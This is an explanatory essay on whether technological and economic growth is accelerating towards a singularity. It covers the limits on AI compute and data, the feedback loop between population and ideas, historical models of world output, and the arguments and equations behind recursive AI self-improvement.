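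One reply is that lists by different people show the same pattern. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes a list that Modis compiled from 13 sources, including himself. But combining lists does not remove a bias they all share. The pattern also does not establish where the trend is going. Modis fitted an S-curve to his own list and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990.

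In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tested the two curves against events. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve put the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI and other fields. This is a weak test, because it may take decades to recognise a milestone. Historians could well choose 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI.

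Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the idea that better tools must speed up progress. They argued in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to write this software people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to copy it, or build an equivalent from scratch (AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*). They thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 because each discovery about the brain reveals more complexity and demands more specialised knowledge, a problem they called the complexity brake. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, replied that the brain's basic design has to fit in the genome, which holds a modest amount of information, and that much of the brain repeats the same patterns.

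AI developers have since largely bypassed this dispute by training large neural networks on data, without a detailed understanding of the brain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks lasting seconds. The brain's complexity did not prevent this progress, but the more general claim that research gets harder as a field advances does not depend on the brain and remains a serious objection.

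Transport is the clearest problem for the premise that a new method takes over. Concorde, a successor to the ordinary jet, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned far more fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom largely confined its supersonic flights to routes over the sea. Too few customers would pay for the extra speed, and no other supersonic airliner replaced Concorde when it retired.

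Kurzweil defends the law by saying it applies to information technologies. The evidence fits this narrower version better, since most of the five technologies that improved fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data are used to store, process or read information. But it is unclear which technologies belong in this category. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, Kurzweil counted nanotechnology as an information technology and therefore expected its capability to double about every year. If people can add a field to the category because they expect it to improve quickly, and remove it when it does not, no failure would count against the law.

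Modis accepts that one S-curve follows another but argues that together they form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He treats shorter product lifetimes as a sign that a technology is nearing its limit. If a computer maker replaces its models three times as often as it used to, he estimates that the underlying technology has reached about 87% of its ceiling. Kurzweil would see the same change as evidence of acceleration. But the ceiling of the larger curve is no easier to estimate from early data than that of a single technology. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. His reference Intel chip had 3.1 billion, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. Nvidia's A100 had 54 billion by 2020, although it is a graphics processor and Modis was tracking Intel's general-purpose ones.

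### What could slow the growth of AI's inputs

AI progress has relied on inputs that cannot keep growing at their recent rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Cheaper chips explain little of this growth, because when the cost of computing falls by 17% a year, the same money buys only 1.2 times as much computing as the year before. The remaining factor of more than three comes mainly from spending more, training for longer and using less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster.

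Spending has a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a cost equal to 1% of a country's economic output would exceed its entire output in just over five years. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Investors could stop much earlier if revenue disappoints, while high revenue would let companies spend more. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending forecasts to project that its computation will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

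Chips and electricity could also run short. Epoch AI has estimated that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, roughly half the growth factor for the largest training runs. If those runs made up the difference by using a larger share of the chips, their share would double every year. Starting from 1% of the world's supply, the largest run would need all of it within seven years. The power required for the largest runs has more than doubled each year. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI expected power and chip manufacturing to become limits before data did, but still thought that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. A later Epoch AI article predicted a slowdown because larger computing sites take longer to build.

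Local opposition may add to these delays. In 2026, residents of many American towns opposed new data centres because of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can build elsewhere, so a local restriction does not cap total computing. But finding another site with enough power takes time, and fewer towns may be willing to host data centres.

The limit for data may be close. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers already have a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can produce many attempts and learn from those that a computer verifies as correct. This looks like the kind of succession Kurzweil describes, but it may not extend to fields such as biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment. *The Economics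 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. They can already take three months or more, and a run that lasted several years would finish with outdated methods. Developers can partly avoid this problem by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again.

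### How slower growth in computation would affect capability

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what such a slowdown would do to the time horizon, a measure of AI capability from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

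Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training, and E the computation used for research experiments. A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computation to reach the same capability. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on the product of A and C. In the second, λ sets how much additional experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find improvements as A rises.

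Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β)E^λ. For this rate to stay constant, A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. A slowdown in computation therefore reduces the growth of training and, soon afterwards, the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If F is a power law, and training and experiments grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computation. If computation slows from quadrupling to doubling every year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

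When the model uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same algorithms and differed mainly in training computation. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with computation in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. If that levelling off is real, the slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

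This test supports the link between training computation and capability, but not the assumption that research depends on computation alone. Past trends cannot show whether it does, because computation and the time horizon both grew steadily, just as production and time did in the comparisons of Wright's law with Moore's. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computation still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that did research themselves and found better algorithms without proportionally more experiments would make a larger difference, but the main model assumes this does not happen.

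METR's own researchers expected a milder slowdown. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they predicted that limits on computation would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring month-long tasks sooner. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI systems will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If so, these systems would arrive at about the time when, on OpenAI's forecasts, growth in computation starts to slow, and the length of any delay would depend on how well the systems' research could compensate for that slowdown.

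## Population and economic growth over the very long run

Moore's law and the falling price of solar power are exponential trends that have lasted for decades. Over thousands of years, the human population seems to have grown faster than exponentially. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) collects estimates in which the population took more than 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 1, under 300 years from 1500, and under 40 years from 1950. Kremer and some other economists explain this by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people.

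### From the feedback loop to a singularity

Kremer's simplest model combines two assumptions. One comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when technology raises incomes above subsistence, the population grows until incomes fall back. They fall because land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. If output is AP^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1, then income per person is A/P^(1−α). For income to stay at subsistence, P^(1−α) must grow as fast as A, which means:

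(dP/dt)/P = (1/(1−α)) × (dA/dt)/A

If 1−α is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. There is good evidence for this half of the loop. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better technology had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

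The other assumption is about ideas. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a hundred people use it or a million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention raises productivity by a fixed percentage, technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = gP

Here g is the average person's contribution. Putting this into the first equation gives:

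dP/dt = cP², where c = g/(1−α)

This is the standard growth equation with a growth exponent of 2. Dividing both sides by P² shows that 1/P falls by the same amount, c, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when P becomes infinite. The time until then is one divided by the current growth rate, so a population growing at 2% a year would become infinite in 50 years.

Kremer's model can still produce a singularity if ideas become harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With a constant population, technology's growth rate would then fall towards zero. But the model's growing population more than offsets this, and the growth exponent is still 5/3.

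### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published the best-known version of this result in *Science* in November 1960. They argued that people who communicate can work together against nature, so a larger population may grow faster. They then fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

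N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population in year t, and it reaches infinity in November 2026, with a stated margin of error of five and a half years. The growth exponent is about 2.01, almost the same as in Kremer's simplest model. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time reported in 1960, in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite.

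The table compares the formula with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast looked good for three decades after publication, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates its failure to the 1990s. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem sooner. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then declined, while the formula's growth rate kept rising and overtook it in the 1970s. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for another two decades only because it had started higher. At the start of 2025,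 the formula's growth rate was 53% a year, while the real rate was below 1%.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the loop ended and new ideas began to raise incomes instead of population. Technology eventually improved faster than populations could grow, so income per person rose. Higher incomes at first sped up population growth, partly because fewer people died young, but beyond some level they led to fewer births. Raising a child cost parents more in lost wages, especially as women's pay rose, and many chose to have fewer children and educate them for longer.

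Von Foerster and his co-authors called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, considers this idea of a self-regulating population more important to the paper than its predicted doomsday date. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have about 2.2 today. Some governments, notably China's, restricted births, but birth rates also fell across most of the world without such limits.

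### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested the feedback loop on 37 population estimates going back to one million BC. If the population growth rate is proportional to population, plotting one against the other should give a straight line through zero. The data roughly fit such a line until growth slowed in recent decades. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly changed the result. Extending that line from 1960 would put the singularity in about 2023. But the slope was twice as steep when he used only 11 evenly spaced estimates, so the data do not determine the date well.

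A correlation over time cannot show that population caused the growth, because any two things that rise together are correlated. Kremer therefore compared societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, such as those of the Americas and Australia. As the model predicts, societies that began with more land, and so probably more people, later had faster technological progress. This is better evidence about causes, but there are only a few such societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

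### Hanson's separate periods of exponential growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) proposed that world output grew exponentially within each of a few long periods, and that new ways of living occasionally made growth much faster. He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most came from DeLong (1998), who combined population figures with estimates of income per person.

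A sum of exponentials can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of an otherwise stagnant economy and doubles every 15 years. Total output at first grows by about 0.05% a year. After a century, the new sector is half of the economy, and output grows by 2.4% a year. Growth then levels off near 4.7%, the new sector's constant growth rate.

In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC. Industry had a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition to it was so gradual that it became dominant only in 2020. A simpler sum of four exponentials ended with a doubling time of 15 years. Both fits differed from the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

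Hanson then calculated that if there were another jump of similar size, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Some of his methods dated this jump to 2067 or 2075, while others gave 1976 or 1996, which had already passed. These forecasts are based on only two transitions between economies, plus a comparison with the growth of animal brains.

The models did reasonably well on past data. Using figures up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. More recent growth also counts against the preferred model, but because it has been too slow. The world economy took 19 years to double from 2000 and shows no sign of approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years.

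### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a model of continuous acceleration but added random shocks. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, but shocks such as plagues and wars can delay or hasten it and affect later growth. He estimated a growth exponent of about 1.55. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes output from AD 1 to 1973 with a similar curve, whose exponent is 1.5.

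Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a singularity avoidable, but it did not. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date of the singularity was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching one was 1 in 10^69, though that figure does not include the chance that the model's equation is wrong.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to data up to one date and forecasting output at the next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high relative to the forecasts. Since 1990, output has been unusually low. The errors should not cluster like this if the model were right, so the 19th century looks like a real break with the past.

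Growth since 2019 has fallen further below the accelerating path. An exponent of 1.55 and a singularity in 2047 imply that the world economy should be growing by almost 9% a year in 2026, but in the mid-2020s it has grown by about 3% a year. The model allows for slow periods, but each one pushes back the likely date of the singularity.

Roodman reads the singularity as a sign of instability. He does not expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. Johansen and Sornette had drawn a related conclusion in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They estimated a singularity around 2052 for both population and the economy, and interpreted it as a transition to some new pattern of growth.

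### How much the ancient data can support

These studies are not independent. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 mainly from a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison, whose income figures DeLong used, also relied heavily on that atlas for years before 1500. Early output figures are mostly derived from population figures. Roodman's series, for example, begins with 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year each. Population and output may therefore show the same ancient pattern because they rest on the same guesses.

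Whether population growth appears to have sped up or slowed down can depend on a single guess, the world population in the year 1. Kremer's figure of 170 million implies that the population doubled about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth accelerated. Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million for the year 1. If the other figures stay the same, the doubling time was 1,600 years before that date and 3,000 years after it, so growth slowed down.

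Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most detailed criticism of this evidence. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what he called "a single speculative paragraph" in an earlier book. He also examined newer archaeological estimates, some of which infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Most did not clearly show steady acceleration, and the best-grounded ones weakly contradicted it. He concluded that growth had certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost no evidence showed that this was part of a much older trend.

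Kremer had anticipated part of the problem. He argued that random errors should hide his pattern, because when a population estimate is too low, the growth after it looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. This argument is reasonable for random errors, but it does not help if historians filled gaps using a shared idea of how populations grow.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in a reply that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but provided little evidence against it. Growth was still far slower in prehistory than under farming, and it clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He also distrusted the radiocarbon estimates, because changes in how people live also affect what they leave behind.

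In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, which means an exponent of 2. Roodman is right that a lower exponent, such as his own 1.55, still leads to a singularity. But a lower exponent also makes the claim harder to test, because the growth rate changes less and errors in the data can more easily hide the change.

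### One acceleration or several jumps

The disagreement is partly about which explanation is simpler. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because a model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters and should fit better even if it is wrong. He also notes that three plain exponentials fit the years after 1500 badly. Hanson's preferred model avoids this problem by making the shift to industry gradual, but that requires an extra parameter.

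The evidence about causes better supports separate jumps. Farming could spread only after people domesticated plants and animals, and Christiano agrees that food production could raise growth abruptly once it overtook foraging. The Industrial Revolution had different causes, including new science, new institutions and the use of coal. The clustered errors in Roodman's model also suggest a jump, and he has said that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

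The two explanations can be combined. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) models the loop between people and ideas and reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a sudden rise. In his simulations, the most important cause of the rise was that inventors received a larger share of the value of their ideas. The loop could therefore have operated for thousands of years and still have needed a change in institutions to produce modern growth.

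The number of jumps matters less for forecasts than whether they share a cause. Hanson believed in jumps and still predicted an economy that doubles within weeks. Garfinkel's one-off transition, by contrast, gives no reason to expect another. If farming and industry sped up growth for unrelated reasons, the size of those two jumps is very weak evidence about a third jump.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

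The loop broke because higher output no longer led to more people. If AI systems could do the work of inventors, higher output could pay for more of these systems, and the number of inventors, human or AI, would again grow with the economy. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives this as one reason output could grow by more than 30% a year this century. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another growth explosion.

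History partly supports this argument. Growth became many times faster at least once in the past few centuries, so the steady growth of the past hundred years is not a permanent rule. Falling birth rates also explain the recent slowdown in population growth without any limit on ideas. They would not slow an economy that could produce its own inventors.

The past century offers weaker support for the other half of the loop, in which more people make technology grow faster. According to Open Philanthropy, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, while the world's population has grown fivefold. If technology's growth rate were proportional to the number of people, as in Kremer's simplest model, it should have risen fivefold too. His more general model can explain the steady rate if ideas have become harder to find.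 The effect of adding AI inventors would then depend on how much harder, and ancient population figures are far too rough to determine that.

AI would also take the model well outside the range of past experience. The world's population has never grown faster than about 2.1% a year, and children take about two decades to become inventors, but companies can copy an AI system as fast as they can supply computers to run it. No historical period shows what happens to invention when the number of inventors doubles in a year while laboratories, factories and the number of people who must adopt the results grow much more slowly.

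## The argument and mathematics of recursive self-improvement

If AI systems became inventors, one of the first things they could work on is AI itself. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, described the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He named it an intelligence explosion in 1965.

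### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
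4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

According to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Good thought it "more probable than not" that the first such machine would arrive in the twentieth century. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but the fourth step does not follow from the other three, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount or take longer to do it.

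The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that people could dispute each part separately. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
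2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if AI never compressed years of progress into months.

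### Testing the premises

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a physical machine, which engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. But in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

This premise now looks much stronger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent work by AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. AI still falls short of experienced people on some tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that the company's researchers can complete in hours or days.

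Chalmers's case for the second premise depends on whether people can extend the method that produces AI. Some ways of producing intelligence are hard to extend. Parents cannot have more intelligent children by repeating the usual method more carefully, and a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It would be a strange coincidence if such methods stopped working exactly at the human level.

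Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He explains how this thesis could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, infinitely many improvements would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total.

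Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow. He points out that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it does not show that large gains would continue through many generations. He also doubts that the example is about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

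Chalmers can avoid part of this objection because his argument does not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It requires some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the others people care about. But it is also uncertain whether such an ability exists. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, warns that a system can keep producing better-performing successors while its method of improving them stays the same. Better performance on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system has become better at AI research.

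Thorstad's other objections include physical limits, bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, because exponentially more computation has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The evidence from games is weak, because the ratings are logarithms of playing strength.

### Why earlier tools did not cause an explosion

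People have long used tools to make better tools. In 2008 this was one subject of a debate between Robin Hanson, the economist who divided history into periods of exponential growth, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Their blog posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky argued that culture and technology had advanced enormously while the human brain, which does the designing, stayed almost the same, whereas a self-improving AI would change the designer. Hanson doubted that this would let one project get far ahead of everyone else, because progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread between organisations. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and meant its tools to help it invent better ones. The laboratory influenced the whole computer industry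 but never got ahead of it. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop had been too weak, because a mouse and a screen did little to speed up the thinking behind the next invention.

Computer chips are a more important example. Engineers have used computers to lay out and check new chips for decades, and could not design a modern chip without them. Yet the time it took for the number of transistors on a chip to double stayed at about two years. Thorstad attributes this to ideas becoming harder to find, since semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chan and colleagues point out that AI, unlike the computers used in chip design, could take over a growing share of the research instead of helping with one part of it.

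The two explanations are plausible and compatible with each other. A feedback loop speeds up when the extra help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, so it is useful to put both into one equation.

### The standard model

Most mathematical work on the subject starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

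Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, so doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much work. Economists often put a constant in front, which changes the speed of growth but not its shape.

The exponent λ describes what extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

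(dA/dt)/A = L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is divided by 2^β each time the technology doubles. Under steady growth, the technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the research input, as in the similar model that Whitfill and colleagues used for computation. Here the input is labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, doubling the research effort eventually doubles the technology twice, a fourfold improvement.

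Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour depends on the hardware C and on how efficiently the software uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If the hardware is fixed, C^λ is a constant and the equation has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Since λ equals rβ, this is the same as:

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

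β is positive whenever ideas get harder to find, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. Meanwhile the remaining improvements have become 2^β times harder to find in percentage terms. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

The table shows how much this matters when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings improve the technology about a thousandfold.

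| β | r | p | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 19% less time | 4.7 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but growth still accelerates in the last row because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to rule out acceleration. His objection is stronger against the assumption that λ and β keep the same values through ten doublings or more, since nothing in the equation implies that they should.

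Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. The philosopher Toby Ord's paper for Forethought, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, written here as p. The difference is easy to miss because both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values can differ widely. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then λ/β is 2 and the exponent is 1.25.

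The model also covers research that AI only partly automates. Suppose that a 1% increase in AI labour raises total research labour by s%, where s is 1 under full automation and 0 if AI does nothing useful. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β, which is above 1 only if s is larger than 1/r. When r is 2, AI would have to supply more than half of the research labour in this sense, and when r is 1.4, more than about 71%. This is a simple explanation for the history of chip design. Computers contributed to the loop for decades, but people supplied so much of the labour that the computers' contribution could have stayed below the threshold.

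Setting L equal to CA is a strong assumption. It is most natural when software needs less compute to run, because the same hardware can run proportionally more copies of an AI researcher. If developers instead learn to train a more capable system on the same hardware, the number of copies may not rise. Chan and colleagues assume that the extra capability is equivalent to having proportionally more researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable. It could overstate or understate the benefit, and would understate it if a single brilliant researcher could achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could.

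### How the pace could rise tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the model to estimate how quickly AI research would speed up after full automation. They average published estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The ratio r and the exponent p are both about 1.39 here, but only because β is close to 1.

The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after A doubles log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5.

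They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software has been reducing the computation needed for training. The next doublings would take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, AI software would therefore be improving ten times as fast as today. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the same equation continued to apply, all the later doublings would take less than two months in total, and A would reach infinity about 19 months after the start. The equation would clearly have to stop applying before then.

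The λ of 1.40 used in this calculation is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of the model. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas economists normally expect progress to less than double. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and λ − β only 0.28. The tenfold speed-up would then need about 12 doublings and take 23 months. The estimates of r are also very uncertain, and values below 1 would mean no acceleration.

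The calculation also assumes that a fully automated workforce would begin at today's pace, which leaves out a possible jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, each day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of eight hours. Together, these figures imply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. AI companies now employ thousands. If expert-level AI researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, research could speed up greatly before the feedback loop completed its first round. But these researchers would all have to share the same hardware for their experiments, a limit that the model leaves out.

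### Solomonoff's example and the importance of generation time

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler way for computer speed to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the research. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, after which the speed is infinite.

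Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because the researchers think faster without necessarily thinking better. In the standard model, it corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so that each improvement is as easy to find as the last. This was never true of improvements to chips, which needed more and more researchers. But Ord identified the decisive assumption as the time for one round of the loop shrinking to zero, which is the only reason Solomonoff's example reaches infinity.

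If each round doubles the speed, as in Solomonoff's example, but no round can take less than a month, the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later round takes one month. After four years, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, these computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start. They would continue to double every month, which is extremely rapid but still exponential growth.

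Speed would not become infinite even if the gains grew with each round. If each round took a month and the gains were twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold and so on, speed would rise by a factor of about 3 × 10²³ in a year. This growth is super-exponential, but speed would still be finite on every date.

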